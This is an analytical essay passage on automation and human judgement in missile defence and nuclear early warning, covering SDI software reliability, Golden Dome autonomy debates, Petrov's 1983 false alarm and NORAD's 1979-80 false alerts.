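In April 1984 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned officials about the Strategic Defense Initiative, including George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to press accounts, the officials acknowledged that the weapons might have to fire at such short notice that computers would make the decision. When Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the process, Keyworth said he had not.

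Senator Joe Biden asked whether a mistake might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. When he suggested that the president himself could make the mistake, Cooper said that technology might prevent it. Biden replied that he was now convinced Cooper should not be running the programme.

The officials were right about the timing. Stein and colleagues estimate that the SS-18, a large Soviet missile, burned for a little over four minutes. That is longer than a Hwasong-18, but still too short to find a president, explain the situation and leave an interceptor time to arrive. A president could take part only by approving the conditions for firing beforehand. That might still count as control if the software applied those conditions correctly, which David Parnas doubted.

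### Parnas and the program nobody could test

Parnas was a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for years on software for US Navy aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on battle management, the software that would track an attack and assign weapons to targets. He resigned that June because he thought the program could never be trustworthy, and he published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He had no general objection to military work.

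Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, it will almost certainly hold fifteen. Similar tests of a program give no such assurance, because a tiny change in input can send it down a completely different path, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Software becomes reliable mainly as people use it, find errors and correct them. Parnas recalled that programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

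A battle-management program would never go through this process. Its designers could not know exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, and nobody could rehearse with thousands of real missiles and exploding warheads. The first real use would be over before a programmer could correct anything. Parnas concluded that even if the program were correct, nobody would have good reason to believe it was.

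The Patriot clock error of 1991 is a good example of what worried him. Engineers found and corrected it only after crews had used the equipment in the field, and there would be no time to do that in a nuclear attack.

Other members of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, replied at the end of 1985. They accepted that a tightly coordinated system might be impossible to build and test, and blamed early designs that had treated software as an afterthought. They proposed loosely linked groups of battle stations, each able to fight with little help from the others. Engineers could test one group thoroughly and infer how a hundred would behave, and a failure in one would not disable the rest. Two groups would waste some interceptors by firing at the same missile, but the panel considered this acceptable.

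This is a good answer to the problem of size. It is less convincing on realism, because even a test of one group needs a realistic enemy. The inference from one group to many also assumes that the groups fail independently. If every station runs the same program and meets the same unexpected decoy, they may all make the same mistake.

A later American design, Brilliant Pebbles, went furthest in this direction. Each orbiting interceptor would carry its own sensor, so it would not need a separate layer of satellites to locate targets. The government cancelled the programme in 1994.

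### The interceptors in service today

The United States has a small working defence against long-range missiles. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, which destroy warheads in space by colliding with them. Because the system intercepts warheads midway through their flight, a person has time to approve the launch of interceptors.

Army National Guard crews operate the system. US Northern Command decides whether to engage, as the witness quoted earlier told Canada's parliament. The interceptors carry no nuclear warhead, so the procedure for a presidential nuclear order does not apply. The government has not published the detailed rules for firing, so outsiders cannot tell how certain the warning must be, when the commander must consult the president or the secretary of defense, or how far down the authority passes if the commander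 is out of contact. As with nuclear pre-delegation, secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to design an attack around the rules, but it also means few people can check them for mistakes.

The crew approves the launch, but engineers decided years earlier what the interceptor will try to hit. According to the American Physical Society, the interceptor's final stage selects its own target by comparing what its infrared sensors detect with stored information about how a warhead should look. The objects first appear to those sensors as points of light about a minute before impact.

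The test record supports Parnas more than it supports his critics. The system is far simpler than the one Reagan's advisers had in mind, yet it hit its target in only 11 of 20 interception tests since 1999, under scripted conditions. Only one test used a salvo, of two interceptors, and no test up to 2021 included complex countermeasures. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and officials have a reason to keep the tests easy because a public failure would weaken deterrence.

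### What Golden Dome is meant to do

Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, has since described a narrower start. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to connect existing sensors and weapons by 2028, to defend against small hostile states and against a surprise attack on US leaders, and to add newer technology by 2035.

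Space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would carry out the whole order. Much of the next year's money depends on a spending bill that the Senate majority leader considered unlikely to pass.

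Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", and its first large tests concentrated on software. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, says the tests checked new links between sensors and weapons and the next ones will be "bigger and more complex". Gibson wants to find out where the system fails. This is the right response to Parnas, but a limited one, because a test range still cannot reproduce an attack by hundreds of missiles from an enemy who is also jamming the radios.

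Supporters say the defence will give the president more time. At a forum in December 2025, Guetlein spoke of providing "decision space" (Reagan Foundation, *Defending the Homeland*, 2025). The reasoning resembles the best argument for Perimeter. A president who expects the defence to stop most of an attack has less reason to launch silo-based missiles on warning, so firing interceptors automatically could slow the decision that matters most. But the benefit depends on the president trusting the defence, and one who knows that the interceptors have missed in nearly half their tests may feel as hurried as before.

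### Porter's case for full autonomy

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, thinks that people will have no part in Golden Dome's firing decisions. She argued this in an August 2025 discussion recorded in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025).

Earlier American defences were designed to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome has to match many interceptors in many places with many missiles. The enemy will jam communications and feed false data to the sensors, so the system must keep working when whole sections of it are cut off. That rules out a central command post where someone watches the entire battle. Decisions have to be made locally and within seconds, and Porter concludes that they must be "fully autonomous". She wants engineers to organise the data for other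 machines, whether or not people can understand it.

Porter's worked example is an interceptor chasing a hypersonic glider, a fast weapon that manoeuvres within the atmosphere. She calculates that the interceptor receives its last update less than about seven seconds before its own sensor has to find the target. The interceptor must therefore guide itself at the end, as homing missiles have done for decades, but this does not rule out human approval of the launch. Her general argument about numbers and jamming is stronger than this example.

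The case also varies with the phase of flight. Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense who took part in the same discussion and largely agreed with her, said that midcourse flight gives a defender 10 or 20 minutes. A person could use that time to approve a response to a whole attack, even if software then assigned the individual shots. Full autonomy is hardest to avoid in boost-phase interception, which Griffin considers "a fool's errand" against intercontinental missiles. He estimates that any given orbiting interceptor has a less than one percent chance of being in range of a launch. If he is right, the government could avoid the hardest question about human control by not building a boost-phase layer.

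Porter's design is close to the decentralised one that the Eastport group offered Parnas. It might be easier to test than a single vast program, but without a shared picture of the battle, nobody can notice that the whole system is making a mistake. The 1985 debate did not stress this drawback. Her warning about false data makes it more serious, since an enemy who can deceive the sensors could perhaps cause interceptors to fire at nothing.

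Others in the industry expect people to keep a supervisory role. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that a Booz Allen Hamilton executive, speaking at a conference that month, described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software recommending interceptions and perhaps two people doing the work of a dozen. It also reports that the Pentagon's slides included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" with no explanation of what it would do.

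### Who moves the setting?

Guetlein's position lies between these views. On 14 September 2026 he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the system could move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Captains of Aegis ships already choose among settings in a similar way.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider. They ask who moves it by deciding that the threat has grown, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes it move. Both support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it. They complain that the government has been buying sensors and interceptors without asking any company for the rules that connect them.

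Evidence for changing how much authority the software has would probably come from intelligence, troop movements, alert levels and warning sensors. A commander who acts on intelligence may have hours to think and can exercise real judgment. If the change comes only after satellites detect launches, a person will be too slow, and the software will in effect set its own authority. An enemy could exploit either arrangement, by attacking without visible preparation or by staging a false crisis to push the system into automatic mode before launching something harmless.

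The peacetime setting conflicts with the programme's priority of stopping a surprise attack on the country's leaders, because such an attack would arrive while the setting was still at its most cautious. The weapons planned for 2028 may cope with this where they have minutes to spare. Boost-phase interceptors would not, because waiting for the human approval required in peacetime would use up seconds that a smaller constellation does not have. The government would have to pay for a much larger constellation, accept that it might miss a surprise attack, or leave the system on automatic all the time.

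When a setting can change, people may also be confused about what it currently is, as happened before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003. Golden Dome would connect weapons from several services, and Guetlein said at the Reagan forum that each organisation brings its own rules.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and practising with them. They point to Israel, where a radar detection can set off public warnings within seconds because officials wrote the rules beforehand and refined them over thousands of real launches. This is sensible, but the comparison makes Golden Dome's task look easier than it is. A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. Nobody has ever shot down an intercontinental missile in an attack, so there is no comparable experience to learn from. They also say that nuclear command resolved such questions of authority through doctrine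 and law. That is too generous, since its secret orders once called for attacking China even if China had done nothing.

### The price of a mistaken interception

All of this matters more because firing an interceptor by mistake does harm beyond wasting the interceptor. That harm is certainly less than the harm from launching a nuclear missile by mistake, and far less than the harm from failing to stop a real nuclear missile, which could kill a million people.

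The system's most likely mistake is to shoot down a peaceful rocket. For the first 45 seconds, a space launch can look much like an attack, and Stein and colleagues warn that a system firing after 15 seconds could hit satellite launchers or small research sounding rockets. Some launchers carry astronauts. Countries could announce their launches in advance, and the software could ignore a rocket that left the announced place at the announced time. But an attacker could then fire a missile from there at that time, much as an enemy missile might use the safe lane that an Aegis captain sets aside for returning aircraft.

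Debris would fall on other countries. To stop a North Korean missile in its boost phase, the United States would usually have to hit it over China, and the American Physical Society notes that interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. Collisions in low orbit can also leave fragments in orbit for weeks, months or a few years. Griffin dismissed this concern, arguing that debris would hardly matter in a nuclear war. That is reasonable if the attack is real, but after a false alarm the debris would matter more because there would be no war.

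A false alarm would also use up interceptors. The existing system would fire four or five, each costing about $70 million, at every object it could not identify. One falsely detected missile would therefore use up around a tenth of the American stock, worth some $300 million, and replacements take years to build. A constellation of orbiting interceptors would recover better, because others move into position within about 200 seconds. Still, an attacker might launch cheap decoy rockets to draw fire before sending the real missiles.

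The greatest danger is that another government might misread the interceptors' movements. Space-based interceptors can also destroy satellites, possibly including missile-warning satellites in high orbits. On the day Guetlein described his adjustable controls, the secretary of the Air Force said publicly for the first time that the United States has space control weapons in orbit. Russian or Chinese officers who saw American interceptors suddenly leave their orbits would have to judge whether a computer had made an error or the United States had begun to blind them before a first strike. They might have only minutes to decide, and a leader who suspected a first strike would have a reason to launch on warning. Biden's question in 1984 was about this danger, and better interceptors would not remove it.

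## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and other events designers did not foresee

Engineers who build a warning system have to program it to recognize an attack years before one might happen. They also have to allow for every harmless event that might look like an attack, and nobody can list them all. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles that did not exist, probably because sunlight reached a sensor in a way the designers had not expected.

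### The satellites and the duty officer

Soviet radars could detect American missiles only after they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that this gave Soviet leaders up to fifteen minutes to decide what to do, and that satellites able to see the launches might have extended this to thirty. The satellite system, Oko, entered service in December 1982, although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites in September 1983, while the earlier article counts nine.

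The satellites watched the American missile fields in turn from very elongated orbits. They viewed the fields at such a shallow angle that sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a great deal of air to reach them. The air absorbed much of this light, which made a rocket's exhaust easier to pick out. A computer on the ground determined whether the sensors had detected a launch, and operators could also look at the satellite's picture themselves.

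Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at the satellites' command centre, south of Moscow. He was a software engineer and deputy head of the department responsible for the system's algorithms, so he probably knew more than most officers about how it might fail.

### The alarm

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. A minute later it reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov gave this account thirty years later in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

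The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators who checked the satellite's picture could not see any missiles. According to many accounts, ground radars detected nothing either, and Physics Today lists this among Petrov's reasons for doubt. It could have been only weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because the radars would not have detected a real attack until about fifteen minutes after launch.

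Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alert. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Relations were very tense that autumn, but a surprise attack still seemed unlikely to him. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. Even the strength of the alert made him suspicious, since it had supposedly passed 28 or 29 separate checks. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

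He was not certain, and later put the odds at fifty-fifty. After twenty-three minutes nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

### What the reporting rules asked of him

Retellings often describe Petrov as keeping the alarm from his superiors. The BBC's article begins with this version but later describes his telephone call. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) also gives this version. Podvig's account, in which Petrov reported the alarm but told his superiors it was false, is more convincing because it agrees with what Petrov said.

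It is less clear what his superiors already knew. Podvig thinks the computer's alarm went automatically to the General Staff, the top military headquarters, as other alarms had done. If so, Petrov could not have suppressed it, and his call mattered because it gave his superiors a human assessment to weigh against the computer's alarm. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, reports instead that the satellite data reached the warning system's command post but no false warning went out to the other headquarters.

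The rules, as the BBC describes them, required Petrov to inform the leadership without delay and to base his decision on the computer's readouts. The people watching the picture were only a support service. The rules set no limit on how long he could think, but he knew that every second he took left his leaders less time. He reported, as required, but did not base his report on the readouts. He was later reprimanded, officially for mistakes in the logbook. Forden and colleagues write that he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for flaws in equipment that the authorities had rushed into service.

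Podvig found almost no Soviet documents about nuclear accidents, so this history relies on interviews, memoirs and semi-official books. These sources support the main outline: the satellites raised a false alarm, Petrov judged it false and said so, and a high-level commission investigated. The rating on the screen, the number of checks and his estimate of the odds all come from Petrov's memory.

### Sunlight on clouds

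The commission reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted a signal in difficult lighting conditions. Forden and colleagues worked out what those conditions may have been. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up, near the highest point of its orbit. A line from the satellite through the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have pointed at the sun.

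Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one satellite. But at this very shallow angle, high clouds could have reflected a concentrated beam into the infrared sensor. The light would also have missed the thickest part of the atmosphere, which the designers were relying on to absorb it. The computer would have reported a new launch each time the sun caught another cloud.

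The three physicists call this a guess, though it explains both the timing and the series of reported launches. If they are right, the designers had foreseen the problem of sunlight, but the viewing angle they chose to reduce it made it much worse for a few minutes. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, high over the Atlantic, to watch the same fields from a different direction, so that the sun could not produce the same reflection in both satellites at once.

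### Could the alarm have started a war?

Podvig thinks people exaggerate the danger. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command to connect the system. Even after that command, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch. The worst outcome he considers plausible is that the leaders would have sent the preliminary command. He also thinks someone higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov.

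Blair (2014) disagrees with Podvig about the policy, writing that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. General Korobushin's recollections support Blair, but he too said that an attack needed radar confirmation, and in 1983 there was nothing for radar to track. So even if Podvig is wrong about the policy, radar would probably not have confirmed the alarm. We can't know from either account how well frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. Soviet preparations might also have alarmed the Americans.

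### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a warning system encounters 1,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and patches of glare, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking each one for an attack. It will produce one false alarm every ten years on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks. It will then produce about one real alarm every 1,000 years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore only about 1 percent.

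Engineers could raise the alarm threshold. If this made false alarms ten times rarer but reduced detection to 90 percent, about 8 percent of alarms would be real. The system would also miss one attack in ten, instead of one in a hundred.

A second sensor can do much better. Suppose it always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 100. Confirmed false alarms would then occur about once in 1,000 years, as often as real attacks, so about half of all confirmed alarms would be real.

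That improvement depends on the two sensors producing false alarms independently. If some causes always trigger both, the benefit shrinks quickly.

| Share of false alarms with a cause that fools both sensors | How often both raise a false alarm | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 percent | Every 500 years | 33% |
| 10 percent | Every 92 years | 8% |
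| All | Every 10 years | 1% |

In the third row, one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, which is enough to remove most of the gain. In the last row, the second sensor adds nothing. Designers cannot easily tell which row describes their system, because they would have to know how often future events will affect both sensors.

A single cause can trigger false alarms from separate sensors. On 25 December 1982, radio noise from the sun triggered warnings from two Soviet radar stations some 3,000 kilometres apart. The same cause is less likely to affect both a satellite and a radar, but RAND points out that some events could look like a genuine launch on both. The obvious example is a real rocket fired for another purpose.

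The figure of 1,000 harmless events is realistic. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 brief conference calls a year about signals from their sensors, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on the website of Podvig's research project. Officers judged that fewer than 100 of these signals a year might threaten North America. The assumed error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too low, since at least two of the roughly 3,000 signals in those years led to a more serious conference of senior officers.

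The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, about half of the alarms from a single sensor would be real, although the screen would look the same. Petrov was roughly estimating this likelihood when he asked himself whether the United States was likely to attack that night. A computer with a fixed threshold does not adjust for it. The same reasoning could mislead an officer during a crisis, when a false alarm would be much more believable.

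### The moon, a falling rocket and two real launches

Four other alarms resulted from assumptions that had seemed reasonable. On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. The designers had assumed that any echo strong enough to register would come from an object within a few thousand kilometres. The radar's signals took about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and the computer matched the echoes to much more recent pulses, which made the moon seem far closer. In the usual account, officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Engineers then changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

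The next two alarms appear in the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which watched for missiles from submarines, detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The software in effect treated any object on such a path as newly launched, so it reported a launch and predicted a point of impact. Senior officers held a conference to assess the threat. The report does not explain how they identified the object, but NORAD kept a catalogue of orbiting objects, with predictions of when they would fall, which probably helped.

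On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. Early in a flight, a radar can predict only a range of possible impact points, which specialists call a threat fan. For one of the four missiles, the fan included part of the United States. The sensors had detected a real missile, but the assumption that a missile on such a course was threatening the country was wrong. Officers again held a conference, and further tracking would have narrowed the fan until it excluded the United States. The Air Force later replaced the Mount Hebo radar with a newer one in California.

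The auditors thought NORAD could have prevented the false attack warnings that test data and a faulty chip caused in its own computers in 1979 and 1980. But they wrote that false alarms like those at Mount Hebo could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from that site. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The Russian system depended on such notices reaching them.

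Accounts differ about what happened next in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin said the following day he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials merely demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. No account suggests that anyone sent a preliminary command. It is not clear who first dismissed the alarm. Norway later improved its procedure for announcing launches.

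Software can sometimes correct its own mistakes. In July 1978 a Soviet radar station at Irkutsk detected a Chinese test missile heading for a Chinese desert, and the computer reported an attack. To save memory, programmers had stored a simplified outline of the area to be defended, and it did not match the real border. After 25 seconds the program had a better estimate of where the missile would land and withdrew the warning. The program could revise its conclusion as more data arrived, so the programmers did not need to foresee this test.

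### Do people handle surprises better than machines?

At a public debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Scharre argued that people can respond flexibly to new conditions, while AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty". A nuclear crisis would be unlike anything in their training data, since nobody has fought a nuclear war of the kind they would have to recognise. He worried that such a system might work well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI to analyse warning data faster so that people would have longer to decide. Neither wanted a machine to decide whether to launch.

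Scharre's general claim about AI no longer holds up well, because AI systems have become much better at adapting to unfamiliar problems. His point about the missing data is still right, but it applies to people too, since no duty officer has ever seen a large nuclear attack.

The people in these cases also knew things that nobody had given the computer, an advantage that had little to do with flexibility. The Thule software had no information about where Khrushchev was, and Oko's had none about American strategy. Engineers could add some of this information to a modern system, but only the facts they expected to matter.

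The best evidence for human judgement may be a less famous incident that Podvig describes. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it. This is more informative than Petrov's case because we know how many centres faced the same problem and how many got it right. But if one centre in thirty obeys a mistaken order, somebody in a larger system will usually obey it too.

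Stories like Petrov's are a selected sample. A false alarm becomes famous if it goes far enough to frighten people before somebody stops it. Thousands of others are dismissed routinely and attract no attention, and one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. We should therefore expect nearly all the known cases to have ended safely, even if people's judgement were much worse than it is.

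Another weakness of the record is that no alarm has ever been real, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. The evidence shows that people can reject false alarms, but not that they would recognise a genuine attack. Petrov's main argument would have been dangerous against an enemy who did begin with five missiles, and Chambers and colleagues think that limited nuclear use is now more likely than a massive surprise attack. Still, his argument made sense in 1983. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

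People also fail to notice that something is wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Keating describes a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst's report was entirely false, and military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it easier for analysts to feel confident while knowing less about where their information comes from.

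Poor equipment may have helped Soviet operators. Podvig writes that they widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable, and so were ready to see a strange signal as a fault. Operators of a more reliable system might lose that readiness. If false alarms came once every ten years, as in the example above, most officers would never see one, and an officer who did might find it much harder to disbelieve.

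### Rules that do not depend on foresight

Engineers usually respond to an unexpected alarm by correcting its cause. They modified the Thule system to filter out radar echoes from the moon and added a second viewing angle to Oko. These corrections were sensible, but each protected mainly against a repeat of the alarm that prompted it.

Other design choices work even when no one predicted the cause of an alarm. Requiring a second kind of sensor can stop an alarm caused by glare or a strange radar echo, but not one caused by a real rocket on a harmless flight. A rule that makes leaders wait is more useful then, because the rocket's course will become clear. The Soviet preliminary command similarly gave leaders time by letting them prepare to retaliate without launching anything.

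The people who stopped these alarms also relied on arrangements that others had made. Petrov could check the computer against a picture because the designers had provided one, and he could report his doubts because there were several headquarters above him and no one at his post could launch a missile. The outcome depended on both his judgement and the rules he worked under.

Procedures could also make it easier for operators to express doubt. The article on the 1980 alarms argues that the checklists then in use might have worked better with an option such as "I don't trust this thing". Officers followed the steps they had, none of which allowed for a display that was behaving strangely for no known reason. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated at the time, asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every possible situation, and seem to have doubted it. Designers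 can include an instruction to stop and question the machine without knowing what will go wrong.

Podvig thinks that perhaps the most important reason false alarms did not lead to disaster was the Soviet decision not to rely on launch on warning. That protection may be weaker today. In 2020 Russia said publicly that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or other weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have not changed much and that the wording is partly meant to keep enemies uncertain. If Russia has in fact moved towards launch on warning, an officer in Petrov's position would have fewer safeguards above him in the chain of command.

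## NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980: controlling changes to warning software

On 9 November 1979, screens in American command centres showed a mass Soviet missile attack that was only part of a test. In June 1980, they showed false attacks again because a computer part had failed. Each time, the errors arose in NORAD's computers, while the satellites and radars worked correctly.

An alarm threshold is of little use if someone can change the program that applies it without anyone noticing. Configuration control is meant to prevent this by specifying which version of the program is in use, who may change it, and what tests must come first. NORAD had some of these rules in 1979 and added others because of the false alarms.

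### A test attack on the live screens

Engineers were still developing NORAD's 427M computer system, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, while officers used it to watch for an attack. NORAD officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), they did not get the money.

On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack passed from a test into the live warning display. The system automatically sent it to other command centres, including the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described what followed in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines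 alone. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the total as 1,400.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that this data did not match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and reports that the test data went out for three minutes.

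Engineers at NORAD were deliberately running a test in 1979 when its output reached the live display, and nobody established how. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) informed NATO allies that part of a recorded test scenario had gone out in error. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and accounts such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still repeat this. They are right that the data came from a recorded test, but wrong that the test was run by mistake. A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months trying to find out how the output reached the display. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge, then reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, the Message Generator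 Recorder. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

Nobody could identify the path the test data took into the live system, so the only reliable protection was to run tests on equipment with no connection to it. If a technician had picked up the wrong tape, better labels and stricter supervision might have been enough.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned first. But four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar that was not yet in service treated a simulated missile as real. On 6 March, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was set to the wrong position during a test. The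 documents disagree about whether the operator there or a colleague in the United States made the mistake.

An error still occurred in the second test, but the precautions made it harmless. Everyone had received 72 hours' notice, a telephone line was open and a general was watching, so officers recognised the data as false at once.

### Zeros that became missiles

The June alarms had a different cause, a failed circuit in a small computer called a multiplexer. The multiplexer assembled the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the circuit failed, the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s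 at random. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, which the receiving centre displayed as an attack.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a backup command centre's showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody took alert action. The longer alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. This timeline draws on Hart and Goldwater, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and a NORAD chronology from the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*.

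| Minutes after the first display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and 200 soon afterwards |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen, which had cleared, shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first conference; the screen then shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already landed |
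| 24 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had good reasons to reject the data within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different attacks. Yet it took half an hour to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the second conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling it had the side effect of launching an aircraft.

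The fault may also explain a famous story told by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA. Gates wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979. But the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit 3 June better, so Gates may have combined two events.

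### The missing error check

In August, Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that the alarms had three causes: the failed circuit, programs that did too little to detect errors, and NORAD's inability to see what it was sending. He thought correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner.

The second cause involves how computers store digits, as patterns of ones and zeros called bits. In the usual codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so a small fault can turn one into the other. The simplest protection is an extra bit that records whether the number of ones is odd or even. If one bit changes during transmission, the extra bit no longer matches the count and the receiver rejects the data.

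NORAD's system had simple checks of this general kind, but it removed and restored them as messages moved between machines. If a machine damages a digit and then calculates a new check from the damaged digit, the check will not detect the error. Engineers corrected this soon after the alarms by keeping the checks in place from end to end. Brown still thought the same failure would probably get false messages past the checks, because it produced errors in bursts. Two changed bits, for example, can cancel each other out in an odd-or-even check.

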